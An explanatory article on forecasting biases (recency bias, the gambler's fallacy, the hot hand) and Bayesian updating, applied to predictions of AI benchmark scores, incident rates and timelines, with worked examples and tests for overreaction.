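# How People Forecast AI Capabilities and Incidents After Recent Results

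## What are recency bias and the gambler's fallacy, and what do they predict about AI forecasts?

Recency bias and the gambler's fallacy are two errors in predicting the next event in a series. Someone with recency bias gives the latest results too much weight relative to earlier ones. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects a run of independent outcomes to reverse, for example by thinking that tails is due after several heads in a row. Psychologists and economists have studied both errors for more than half a century, mostly with coins, roulette wheels, basketball players and share prices. Both could also distort forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because evidence about AI arrives as a series of model releases and reported accidents.

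Suppose an AI system has taken eight tests of the same kind. It failed the second and fourth and passed the rest, so its last four results are all passes. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that it passes the ninth. Six passes out of eight suggest about 75%. A forecaster who is impressed by the four straight passes might say 90%, and one who thinks a failure is due might say 60%.

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) put 900 people in nearly this position. Each participant looked at the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided, for each, whether to "count on" a success next. Some read that the outcomes came from an AI model's predictions of share prices, others from a human forecaster's, and others from dice. One sequence had exactly the pattern above, and another had it in reverse, with the four successes at the start. Both contain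 six successes, so any difference between a person's answers to the two is a reaction to timing alone.

### Who makes forecasts about AI, and why

A judgemental forecast is a prediction that a person makes by weighing evidence rather than by using a statistical formula. A basketball fan who watches the first half and gives the home team a 70% chance of winning has made one. Many of the best-known predictions about AI are judgemental forecasts. Research groups survey AI specialists or convene panels of them. Some panels also include superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments and may know much less about AI than the specialists do. On online platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can post a probability and revise it when news arrives. The platform then publishes an aggregate forecast that combines these probabilities, often by taking the median.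 Pollsters ask the general public similar questions.

Companies and governments want these forecasts because they have to act before the event. Several AI developers have published rules that tie particular safeguards to particular levels of capability. Safeguards take time to build, so developers have to estimate in advance when a model will reach each level. Governments face longer delays, since a legislature can take years to bring a law into force. Much of this planning depends on an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A timeline that shifts sharply with every release leads to expensive preparation at the wrong time, and one that barely changes can result in a safeguard or law that comes too late.

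### Base rates and reactions

A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past, and it gives a forecaster a starting point. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) uses two examples: the basketball player LeBron James made about 51% of his shots from the field, and the ball on an American roulette wheel lands on red about 47% of the time. If James makes five shots in a row and a fan raises the chance of the next one above 51%, the fan holds a hot-hand belief, the expectation that a run of successes or failures will continue. If red comes up five times in a row and a gambler lowers the chance of red below 47%, the gambler is committing the gambler's fallacy. The gambler is certainly wrong, because earlier spins have no effect on the next, but the fan could be right if players really do shoot better after a run of made shots.

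Recency bias is broader than hot-hand belief because it doesn't require a streak. A fan who rates a player only on last night's game shows it, and so would a forecaster who abandoned a ten-year view of AI after one disappointing model. Some psychologists call the gambler's fallacy by an older name, "negative recency", which can mislead because the fallacy pushes a forecast away from the latest results.

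Overreaction means moving a forecast further than the new evidence justifies, and underreaction means not moving it far enough. If a careful analyst would put James's next shot at 54% after five makes, a fan who says 70% has overreacted and a fan who stays at 51% has underreacted. At the roulette table, the forecast should not move at all. The gambler's fallacy can look like underreaction when recent results do carry information, because a forecaster who keeps expecting the run to end will move too little. But so will one who has not seen the news or is slow to abandon a published opinion, so a record of underreaction does not by itself prove that anyone committed the gambler's fallacy.

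The usual measure of accuracy for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the case of the eight tests, a forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the system passes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails. If the true chance of a pass is 75%, that forecaster averages 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21 over many such cases. The forecaster who says 60% also averages 0.21, and the one who says 75% averages about 0.19.

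The gap is small, and on any single pass the 90% forecaster gets the best score of the three, so it takes many resolved questions to tell a biased forecaster from a lucky one. Even then, the averages alone can't distinguish the person who trusted the streak too much from the person who expected it to break, because they show the size of the errors but not their direction.

### One streak, opposite predictions

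Rao and Hastie ran six experiments in which people judged sequences of eight outcomes, some ending in runs of two to seven identical results. Some participants thought the outcomes came from a random mechanical device, others from a financial market, and others from a person pursuing a goal. Most often, participants expected the run to continue, and more strongly as it grew longer. They leaned towards expecting a reversal only when the source was a random device and they knew its rate was fixed at 50%.

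In that narrower setting, the expectation of reversal appears robust. *Replication Report* (van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a recent study of the gambler's fallacy and found that the expectation strengthens as the streak gets longer, both when people name the next outcome and when they state a probability. The probability result matters for AI, where many forecasts are probabilities. People who bet their own money also show the bias, though the effect may be modest. *The Gambler's Fallacy and the Hot Hand* (Croson and Sundali, 2005) used videotapes of casino patrons and found small but significant biases consistent with both the gambler's fallacy and the hot hand.

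So four passes in a row can push a forecast up or down. The claim that people are biased fits a forecast of 90% as well as one of 60%, and it predicts nothing until we specify what kind of process people think they are watching. That is hard to do in advance for AI. People might compare a software system to dice because it is a machine, or to an athlete in form because teams of skilled people build each new model. Financial markets may be the nearest parallel. Rao and Hastie report from earlier research that both novices and experts sometimes expect runs in markets to continue and sometimes expect them to reverse. The table shows what each bias would imply after four kinds of AI news.

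| What has just happened | Forecast under recency bias or hot-hand belief | Forecast under the gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Several new models in a row beat the benchmark record | Another large gain | A pause, because progress has run too long |
| Two new models disappoint | Stagnation | A leap, because one is due |
| Three serious incidents occur in a month | More months like it | A calm month |
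| Half a year passes without a serious incident | Continued calm | An incident soon, because one is overdue |

### The hot hand and its correction

To call any forecast in that table a mistake for expecting a run to continue, a researcher has to know how the process behaves. The most famous attempt to find that out, a 1985 study of the hot hand in basketball by the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky, contained an error that went unnoticed for about three decades. In their controlled experiment, 26 players from Cornell University's teams took up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which each should have made about half. On average, players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was too small to rule out chance, and the psychologists concluded that the hot hand was an illusion.

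Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in the arithmetic that shows up with just three flips of a fair coin. For each of the eight possible sequences, one can calculate the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head. TTT and TTH have no such flips. The share is 0 for THT, HTT and HTH, one half for HHT, and 1 for THH and HHH. These six shares average 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Across the six sequences, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average is lower than one half because HHH supplies two of those four heads but counts as only one sequence.

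Each basketball player's shots are one such sequence, so the 1985 comparison had the same fault. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player with a constant 50% chance and 100 shots should have a success rate after three hits about 8 percentage points *below* the rate after three misses. Equal observed rates were therefore evidence of streaks. When they corrected each player's figures, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, and 19 of the 25 players they could compare shot better after hits. For scale, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 12 points in the 2015–16 season.

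Their correction is sound, but it does not show that basketball fans are right. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) re-examined the Cornell data and found strong evidence against randomness in only one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 of 18. They also judged that the four available shooting experiments were too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness.

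Scientific American's *Your Brain Looks for ‘Winning Streaks’ Everywhere*, an opinion article that defends the 1985 conclusion, cites 12 NBA seasons in which players made 45% of shots after a make and 46% after a miss. Miller and Sanjurjo object that opponents guard a hot player more closely, which could hide a real effect in this sort of data.

There is probably some hot hand in basketball, but people probably exaggerate it. Gilovich's team surveyed Philadelphia 76ers players, who estimated that they made 25 percent more shots after a make. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, accepts that the 1985 test failed but still finds convincing evidence that fans think the effect is much larger than it is. A forecaster who expects AI progress to continue could likewise be right about the direction and wrong about the amount.

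### Capability scores and incident counts

How much weight a recent AI result deserves depends on the kind of series it belongs to. If one unchanged system took all eight tests and they were equally hard, the order of the results carries almost no information, and 75% is a sensible forecast. If eight successive versions took one test each, the two failures came from older versions and the four newest versions all passed, so a forecast well above 75% is reasonable.

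Forecasts of capability mostly concern the second situation. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare systems, and scores mostly rise over time as developers release better models. The record on an unchanged benchmark cannot fall. If the record stood at 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% on four dates six months apart, a forecaster who weighted all four equally would predict 42.5% for the next date, which is lower than a score some system has already reached. Two simple rules do better. A no-change forecast predicts that the latest value will persist, here 65%, and trend extrapolation extends the past rate of change, here to 80%. Both rules rightly give the newest figures heavy weight.

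Recent results can still mislead in such a series. A steady climb has to flatten because no score can pass 100%, and a sudden large jump may be partly due to test questions that leaked into a model's training data. But ignoring the latest results is the worse mistake here, and it is tempting for forecasters who have learned to distrust excitement and rely on long-run averages.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, as recorded in a public database. The number of incidents added to a database each month depends on how dangerous the systems are, how many people use them, and what share of the harms people report. If use doubles over a year and the share of harms reported rises from 10% to 15%, the count triples even though each use is as risky as before. A forecaster predicting next year's entries should allow for that growth, but would be overreacting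 if they took it as proof that AI systems had become more dangerous.

Chance alone also produces clusters, and people find this hard to accept. In the Scientific American article, the writer's father lived in a retirement home where about 25 residents died each year, and he wondered why the deaths seemed to come in bunches. If the deaths fell independently at a steady rate of about two a month, any given year would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one month with five or more deaths, and about a four in five chance of at least one month with none.

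Serious AI incidents are rare enough that the same arithmetic roughly applies, although one widely reported case may prompt people to report others. Three in a month, or none for several months, is therefore weak evidence that the underlying rate has changed. But such runs are vivid, and a forecaster without a long record of comparable cases has little to compare them with. There is also less research on how people forecast incidents, since researchers have scored far more forecasts of capabilities.

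## How much should one new result change a forecast?

Bayes' rule is statisticians' standard for how much to revise a forecast. It combines a belief held before new evidence (the prior) with that evidence to give an updated belief (the posterior). In many common cases, the updated forecast is a weighted average of the old forecast and the new data, with weights that depend on how much information each provides. *Posterior mean* (Cook, 2026) works through three such cases, and in each the new forecast lies between the old one and the rate in the new data.

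### When the success rate stays fixed

Suppose an AI system repeatedly attempts one kind of task, with the same unknown chance of success each time. A forecaster initially estimates that chance at 60%, with about as much confidence as ten earlier attempts would justify. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(6, 4), a probability distribution over possible success rates in which the 6 and 4 act as counts of earlier successes and failures. Its mean is 6/10, or 60%.

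Under beta-binomial updating, each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. Four failures in a row turn Beta(6, 4) into Beta(6, 8), and the forecast probability that the next attempt succeeds falls in shrinking steps from 60% to 55%, 50%, 46% and finally 6/14, or about 43%. Because order doesn't matter when the success rate is fixed, four failures scattered among older successes would count the same.

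A forecaster who looks only at the last four attempts, all failures, would forecast 0% for the next one. One who thinks a success is due might forecast 75%. If the Beta(6, 8) belief is sound, the average Brier score on the next attempt is about 0.24 for a forecast of 43%, 0.35 for 75% and 0.43 for 0%. Staying at 60% would average 0.27, so here ignoring the streak gives a better (lower) score than either of those reactions to it.

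If the success rate is fixed, a failure lowers the forecast, or leaves it unchanged if the forecaster already knows the rate for certain, so no prior makes a success "due". Past results make a reversal more likely only when they use something up. After a dealer turns over four red cards from a full deck, the chance that the next card is black is 26 in 48, or 54%. A developer who repairs the fault behind each failure would also make success more likely, but then the success rate has changed, and the forecaster should say why.

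The strength of the prior matters a great deal. Beta(60, 40) and Beta(0.6, 0.4) both have a mean of 60%, but the first stands for a hundred earlier attempts and the second for only one. Four failures lower the first forecast to 58% and the second to 12%. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the online textbook Bayes Rules!, gives an example that varies the amount of new data instead. Two people begin by believing that about 93% of recent films pass the Bechdel test, which requires two women who talk to each other about something other than a man. One checks 13 films and the other 99, and both find that about 46% pass. Their updated estimates are 71% and 53%.

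So two careful people can revise their forecasts by very different amounts after the same four failures if they disagree about how much weight to give the earlier record. They will often disagree about this when forecasting AI, because the earlier attempts may have come from an older model or an easier set of tasks.

### When incidents arrive at an unknown rate

For incidents, the usual model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a steady average rate. A gamma distribution describes the forecaster's belief about that rate. Like the beta, it has two parameters, here a count of events and a length of time. A forecaster who has seen 4 serious incidents in 2 years starts with an estimate of 4/2, or 2 a year. Gamma-Poisson updating adds the new incidents to the count and the new observation period to the time.

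If a forecaster has seen 4 incidents in two years and then sees 3 in one quarter, the new estimate is (4 + 3) / (2 + 0.25), or about 3.1 a year. Multiplying the quarter's count by four gives 12 a year, but that ignores the two earlier years. The estimate of 3.1 is a weighted average of the old rate of 2 and the latest quarter's rate of 12. The old rate gets eight-ninths of the weight because it comes from eight of the nine quarters observed.

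If a year without incidents had followed instead, the estimate would have fallen by a third, to 4 / (2 + 1), or about 1.3 a year. That isn't a reason to relax completely, and it doesn't mean an incident is overdue. With a longer record, the estimate would change less in either case. After 20 incidents in 10 years, the bad quarter would raise it from 2 a year to only 2.2, and the quiet year would lower it to 1.8.

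Clusters of incidents look more informative than they are, partly because people notice them after the fact. At a steady average rate of 2 incidents a year, any particular quarter has about a 1.4% chance of containing 3 or more. But five years contain twenty quarters, so about 25% of five-year spans include at least one such quarter. If the 3 incidents can fall in any three-month stretch, not just a calendar quarter, nearly half of five-year spans include a cluster. A given calendar year has about a 14% chance of no incidents, and roughly half of five-year spans include such a year.

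All of this assumes a constant rate, but AI use has changed. The formula can use any measure of exposure in place of time, as in *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate*, a tutorial on CRAN, the main software archive for the statistical language R. Suppose people used AI four times as much during the bad quarter as they did on average in the two years before. That quarter then counts as a full year, and the estimate is (4 + 3) / (2 + 1), or 2.3 incidents per year of use at the old level. At the new level, this comes to about 9 incidents per calendar year, so a forecast of 12 would still be too high, but not absurdly so.

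A forecaster can also raise an estimate too much by counting linked reports as separate events. If all 3 incidents came from one faulty product, counting them as 1 may be more accurate, and the estimate would then rise only to 2.2 a year, assuming use has returned to its old level.

### When the underlying level moves

Capability scores usually measure a level that changes over time, and each score includes noise from sources such as the choice of test questions. The simplest description of this is the local-level model, in which each observed score is the true level plus random noise, and the true level takes a random step up or down between scores. How much a new score should change a forecast depends on the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise. When this ratio is small, most of the difference between two scores is noise, and as the ratio grows, more of the difference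 is real change.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, gives the best forecast in this model. After each score, the forecaster moves a fraction K of the way from the old forecast to the new score. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the equations for the value K settles at after many scores. Let q be the variance ratio and P the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before a score arrives, as a multiple of the noise variance. Then K = P / (P + 1). Seeing the score reduces the uncertainty from P to K, and the next random step adds q, so P = K + q. Solving these equations gives K of about 0.27 when q is 0.1 and about 0.62 when q is 1.

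The table shows what this means for a forecaster who expected a score of 50 and saw 60.

| Variance ratio (steps to noise) | Weight on the newest score | Weight on the score before it | Total weight on scores older than the last four | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 67% | 51.0 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 20% | 28% | 52.7 |
| 1 | 62% | 24% | 2% | 56.2 |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | almost none | 59.2 |

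Two familiar rules are best at the extremes: a no-change forecast when the scores have no noise, and the plain average of all the scores when the level never moves. *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* (Sabatini, 2026) derives that average as a special case of the filter. Using only the last four scores would lose almost nothing at a ratio of 1 but would discard more than a quarter of the useful weight at 0.1.

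A new result justifies a larger change in the forecast when there are few earlier results. If the forecaster starts with no idea of the level, the first score gets all the weight. At a ratio of 0.1, the second score then gets 52% of the weight when it arrives, the third gets 38% and the fourth gets 33%, and the weight on each new score eventually settles near 27%. Many AI benchmarks are new enough for this to matter.

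The local-level model has no trend, but AI scores usually have one. When they do, a new record that falls short of the trend can be a sound reason to lower a forecast. On the earlier benchmark whose record rose from 20% to 65% in steps of 15 points, trend extrapolation gives 80% for the next model and 95% for the one after. If the next model scores 70%, it sets a record but falls 10 points below the forecast, and K applies to that shortfall. The forecast for the following model should then drop from 95% to about 92% at a ratio of 0.1, or to about 89% at a ratio of 1. It should drop further if the forecaster also comes to doubt the 15-point gain.

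Forecasters have to estimate the ratio, which takes far more scores than most benchmarks have. The ratio may also change over time. In *Martingale unobserved component models*, Shephard (2013) lets it vary in a model that he applies to inflation, so the right discount on old data varies too. The same could happen in AI if a new training method made the level move faster than before. Two reasonable people could then disagree over whether to move 27% or 62% of the way towards a new score, and it would be hard to show from a single revision that either was wrong.

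### Why a rational forecaster can't predict the next revision

Economists have found ways to test forecasts without knowing the right answer at each step. The tests rely on the fact that a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule cannot predict the direction of their next update from what they already know. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) states this property and applies it to AI agents. If a forecaster at 50% expects next month's news to bring the figure to 60% on average, the forecast should already be 60%. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

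The rule concerns the average change, so the most likely change can still be predictable. Suppose serious incidents occur at a steady average rate of 2 a year. The probability of at least one in the next twelve months is then 86.5%. A month without an incident, which has about an 85% chance, should lower the forecast to 84.0% because less time remains. An incident would raise it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average 86.5%. So a steady drift in one direction is not enough to show that a forecast is biased.

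### The belief-movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test for overreaction. They measure belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast's probability over time. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so movement that exceeds this reduction on average suggests overreaction.

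For a single revision from p to a new probability p′, movement minus reduction equals (2p − 1) × (p − p′). The forecaster already knows p, and p′ equals p on average, so the expression averages zero. The test gives a positive result when forecasts tend to move back towards 50%, as when someone goes to 90% on one piece of news and has to lower the forecast after the next.

Their coin example illustrates the equality. Someone watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

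Suppose a forecaster's probability for some AI milestone goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and finally 1, when the milestone arrives. The changes are 0.3, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.09, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to a movement of 0.43. Uncertainty fell by 0.25, from 0.25 to zero, so movement is about 1.7 times the reduction in uncertainty. That ratio doesn't by itself show overreaction, because the perfectly rational coin watcher has a ratio almost as high (movement of 5/16 against a reduction of 3/16) every time the first toss is heads.

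One stream of forecasts therefore proves very little. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a rational person starts at 50%, their movement will exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. They then tighten this cutoff to 2.69, and they believe from numerical work that the true cutoff is about 1.31. Even in a simulation with one particular kind of evidence, where the cutoff was only about 0.65, a movement of 0.43 would have been below it.

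The practical version of the test pools many streams of forecasts and checks whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement across the data is at least 3. A resolved question that starts at 50% should produce a movement of 0.25 on average, so about 12 of them would be enough. Questions that start at 5%, as many about rare accidents would, should produce only about 0.05 each on average, so the test would need more than 60 of them.

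They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting error could inflate this figure, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain all of the excess. People with high excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have it in the second half, which suggests a stable habit. When they ran the test on prices from Betfair, a betting exchange, movement was only about 1% too high after they removed very small trades.

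The test may be especially good at catching recency bias. In simulations with 20 rounds of evidence, a person who exaggerated each new signal by a quarter showed 27% too much movement, while a person who underweighted their prior belief by a quarter at every round, which is close to recency bias, showed 144% too much.

But the test misses some errors. A person who ignores a piece of news can pass, because their forecasts look just like those of a rational person who never received it. The test also has almost no power to detect someone who updates correctly from a bad starting point. In addition, it counts noise in the reported numbers as overreaction, because a random error moves a forecast away and the forecast moves back when the error disappears. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* checked this on a rational actor, and two separate measures, including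 belief movement, wrongly indicated overreaction.

Judging whether someone changes a forecast too much takes more data when the forecast is a date than when it is a probability. A ten-year shift may be excessive for someone who was nearly sure of the date but modest for someone who had no idea. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without information about the scale of a forecaster's uncertainty, any sequence of expected values could be common for a rational person. With that information, the changes can be tested, because their squares should add up, on average, to the reduction in variance. If someone's expected date for general AI goes from 2040 to 2032 and then to 2036, the movement is 64 + 16 = 80 squared years. That would be normal for a person whose range of dates began with a standard deviation of about nine years and has since narrowed to almost nothing. It would be excessive, if it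 happened regularly, for someone whose range had not narrowed. The result applies to the mean date, but surveys and platforms often publish medians, so anyone testing shifts in AI timelines needs each forecaster's whole distribution.

### The error-on-revision test

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a test that suits forecasts of numbers and doesn't require knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. It regresses forecast errors (the outcome minus the new forecast) on forecast revisions (the new forecast minus the old one). If forecasters use their information well, revisions should not predict errors, so the slope should be zero.

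Suppose a forecaster raises a predicted benchmark score from 40 to 60 after an impressive release, and the actual score is 50. The revision is +20 and the error, the actual score minus the revised forecast, is −10. On another benchmark, the same person cuts a forecast from 60 to 50 and the actual score is 55, so the revision is −10 and the error is +5. The slope of error against revision is −0.5, meaning that on average half of each revision was a mistake. A negative slope indicates overreaction and a positive slope indicates underreaction. A slope of +1 would mean that forecasters should have moved twice as far.

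In the local-level model, someone who always predicts that the latest score will repeat would have a slope of about −0.48 at a variance ratio of 0.1 and about −0.33 at a ratio of 1. The slope is negative because noise in the latest score pushes the revision one way and the error the other.

Whether forecasters seem to overreact or underreact can depend on whether the regression uses individual forecasts or their average. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran it on professional forecasts of 22 economic series, including growth, unemployment and interest rates. Individual forecasters typically overreacted, while the average of their forecasts mostly underreacted. The paper's explanation is that each forecaster reacts too strongly to their own information but not at all to what only the others know. The pattern for individuals is still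 in dispute. Jeff Fuhrer (2018) examined individual answers to three surveys of professionals and consumers and found that people significantly underreact to new information. A slow-moving aggregate AI forecast is thus weak evidence about how any single forecaster behaves.

A slope near zero can also result from two errors that cancel. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they would move too far after a rumour or a minor release and not far enough after a decisive result, and pooling both kinds of news would make them look rational. A researcher who can sort the news by strength in advance should run the test separately on each group.

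### What unresolved questions do to both tests

The error-on-revision test needs at least two forecasts of the same quantity, made at different times, and the outcome, to calculate the error. The belief-movement test needs a series of probabilities from each person. Researchers can run it before a question resolves, because the equality holds over any stretch of time, but they must then measure uncertainty from the forecaster's stated probabilities alone. If someone's forecast climbs smoothly to 95% on a milestone that never arrives, the test would show at most too little movement until the deadline, when the drop to zero adds about 0.9 to the movement in one step.

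The number of separate outcomes matters more than the number of people forecasting them. If 500 people forecast the same benchmark and one release surprises them all, their 500 errors are close to a single observation. Augenblick and Rabin accounted for this in their statistics by grouping forecasts by event as well as by person.

Questions about AI often take a form such as "Will an AI system do this by 2030?", which can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the deadline. Suppose forecasters correctly gave each of 100 such questions a 50% chance, and 20 have resolved by 2026. All 20 resolved yes, so the forecasters seem to have underestimated progress, even if half of the 100 will eventually resolve no. Scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed removes this distortion, but it also excludes most long-range questions, including nearly all of those about when general AI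 will arrive.

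## When do people expect a streak to continue, and when to end?

People's expectations after a run of identical results depend largely on what they think produced it. In a computer game at City University in London, the same people formed opposite expectations. Thirty-two students watched a simplified roulette wheel, half red and half blue, spin 200 times. Before each spin they predicted the colour and marked on a scale how confident they felt. They won five pence for each correct prediction and lost five pence for each wrong one.

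Students predicting the colours on a random wheel chose a colour less often the longer it had been coming up, which is the gambler's fallacy. But a run of correct predictions generally made them more confident about the next one, and a run of wrong predictions made them less confident. They expected streaks of a colour to end and their own streaks to continue, even though the colours and their hits and misses followed the same 50:50 pattern.

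In a second experiment, which reversed the task, 33 students in Israel looked at sequences of 21 symbols and judged which of two sources, such as a basketball player's shots or coin tosses, was more likely to have produced each one. They tended to attribute sequences with long runs to the athletes and sequences that switched often to the chance devices. Even sequences that switched half the time, as a fair coin does on average, seemed to them more likely to come from an athlete.

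How random a streak's source seems may matter more than human skill. In another experiment, psychologists told everyone about a streak and varied only the story about what had produced it. The less random the source seemed, the more people expected the streak to continue. Rao and Hastie conclude from this and similar work that people show a hot-hand belief only about human performances they regard as non-random. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010) argue in *The intentional mind and the hot hand* that the important cue is whether observers see an intention behind the streak, which makes it seem likelier to continue.

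This evidence suggests that most people will expect a run of strong AI releases to continue, because skilled teams produce them on purpose. It is less clear what they will expect after a run of accidents, since nobody intends those. Experiments that use sequences produced by an AI system show more directly what people expect from a single system.

According to the Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand*, people expect a human performer's streak to continue when the question gives chance as the alternative explanation. When the question names no alternative, they show the gambler's fallacy and expect even a human performer's streak to end.

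In *Factors Affecting Perceptions of Random Events*, Bradley (2024) found both biases in one group of people judging the same source. He showed 201 online participants 14 tosses of a simulated fair coin and truthfully explained that the tosses were independent. Participants leaned towards a reversal when they bet on the fifteenth toss, but towards a continuation when they estimated how often heads would come next. TheLATTER result conflicts with the replication by van den Berg and colleagues, where stated probabilities also leaned towards reversal. In Rao and Hastie's experiments with chance devices, the lean towards reversal was smaller in probabilities than in yes-or-no predictions. A betting market and a survey could therefore plausibly show different biases about the same AI question, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

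### How one error produces both expectations

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that a small sample must closely resemble its population. People who believe this expect even four coin tosses to contain about two heads. Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler’s and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, estimated the strength of the belief from experiments in which people made up sequences that were supposed to look random. After three heads in a row, people chose heads again only 30% of the time, and after three tails they chose heads 70% of the time. On average, the latest toss changed the chance of choosing heads by about 20 percentage points, the one before it by 12 and the one before that by 9.

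The gambler's fallacy follows directly from belief in the law of small numbers. The hot-hand belief takes another step, which Rabin (2000) explains in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* with an example about financial analysts. Suppose there are three equally common types of analyst, who have good years 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. A believer in the law of small numbers treats each analyst's years as draws without replacement from an urn of four balls. For an average analyst, two of the balls are good years and two are bad. After one good year, only one of the three remaining balls is good, so the believer puts the chance of a second good year at one third, when it is really one half.

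The believer then sees an analyst have two good years in a row and tries to work out which type this is:

| Type of analyst | Real chance of two good years | Chance according to the believer | Correct probability of this type after two good years | Believer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 17% | 29% | 25% |
| Good | 56% | 50% | 64% | 75% |

The believer underestimates how often any type of analyst has two good years in a row, and the underestimate is proportionally largest for weaker analysts. After seeing two good years, the believer therefore concludes too readily that the analyst is good.

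With the same numbers, before seeing any results, everyone should forecast a 50% chance that the next year will be good. After one good year, the correct forecast rises to 58%, but the believer's falls to 44% because a bad year seems due. After two, the correct forecast is 64%, but the believer's jumps to 69% because the unexpected second good year raises their opinion of the analyst.

To keep the mathematics simple, Rabin assumes that the believer pictures a fresh urn every two years, an assumption he calls highly artificial. It makes the believer's forecast drop to 61% after a third good year and climb to 73% after a fourth, a pattern that should not be taken as a description of real people. The model's other main prediction depends less on this assumption. If all analysts were average, a quarter of them would still have two good years in a row, and another quarter would have two bad ones.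 The believer expects only a sixth of each, and so concludes that some analysts are unusually good and others unusually bad. An observer of AI could make the same mistake and conclude from two lucky releases that a developer has a lasting lead.

Rabin and Vayanos replace the urn with something closer to a real series. Each result, such as a mutual fund's yearly return, is the sum of a manager's ability and luck. The investor knows that managers stay for several years but may be replaced, and wrongly believes that a manager's good luck tends to be followed by bad. The mechanism then works as follows:

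1. The investor watches a long history of returns in which luck does not in fact reverse, so there are more streaks than the investor expected.
2. To account for them, the investor comes to believe that managers differ in ability more than they do and that they change more often.
3. A good return now has two effects on the next forecast. It raises the estimate of the current manager's ability, and it makes bad luck seem due.
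4. The second effect is larger at first but fades faster. In one worked case, the belief about ability shrinks by 40% a year and the expected payback by 70%.
5. After a single good return, the investor therefore forecasts a worse one. As the streak grows, the older returns count mostly as evidence of ability, and eventually the investor forecasts that the streak will continue.

Accurate knowledge contributes to the error. An investor who wrongly believed that a new manager arrived every year would forecast correctly, because no manager would stay long enough to seem due for a good or bad year.

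The theory predicts that people who know results are independent will expect a reversal after a streak of any length, and more strongly after a longer one. People who don't know this, and think the source might be changing, should expect short streaks to end and long ones to continue. When the underlying level really does persist, as AI capability does, people should overreact to long streaks and underreact to very long ones, because they think old information goes out of date sooner than it does. They may also underreact to short streaks.

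Under this theory, a forecaster could underreact to the first surprising AI model, overreact after the fourth and underreact again after the fifteenth. But the theory does not specify in advance how many releases make a streak "long", so without an independent estimate of that number, it could be made to fit almost any pattern of AI forecasts. It also assumes that people have watched the series for a long time, and few people have followed any AI benchmark that long.

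### Tests of the turning point

In the best-known test, *Inference from Streaks in Random Outcomes*, Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon (2009) showed people randomly generated sequences of two outcomes and asked for the probability of each outcome coming next. People leaned towards a reversal after short streaks and a continuation after long ones. In a rival model by Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, investors think that company earnings alternate between a reversing phase and a trending phase, so each further repeat makes a reversal seem less likely. Rabin and Vayanos point out that the experiment contradicts this, because people's expectation of a reversal at first grew stronger as a short streak lengthened. Rabin's urn model doesn't fit this finding either, because its expectation of a reversal lasts for only one draw. Rabin and Vayanos's later model allows for it.

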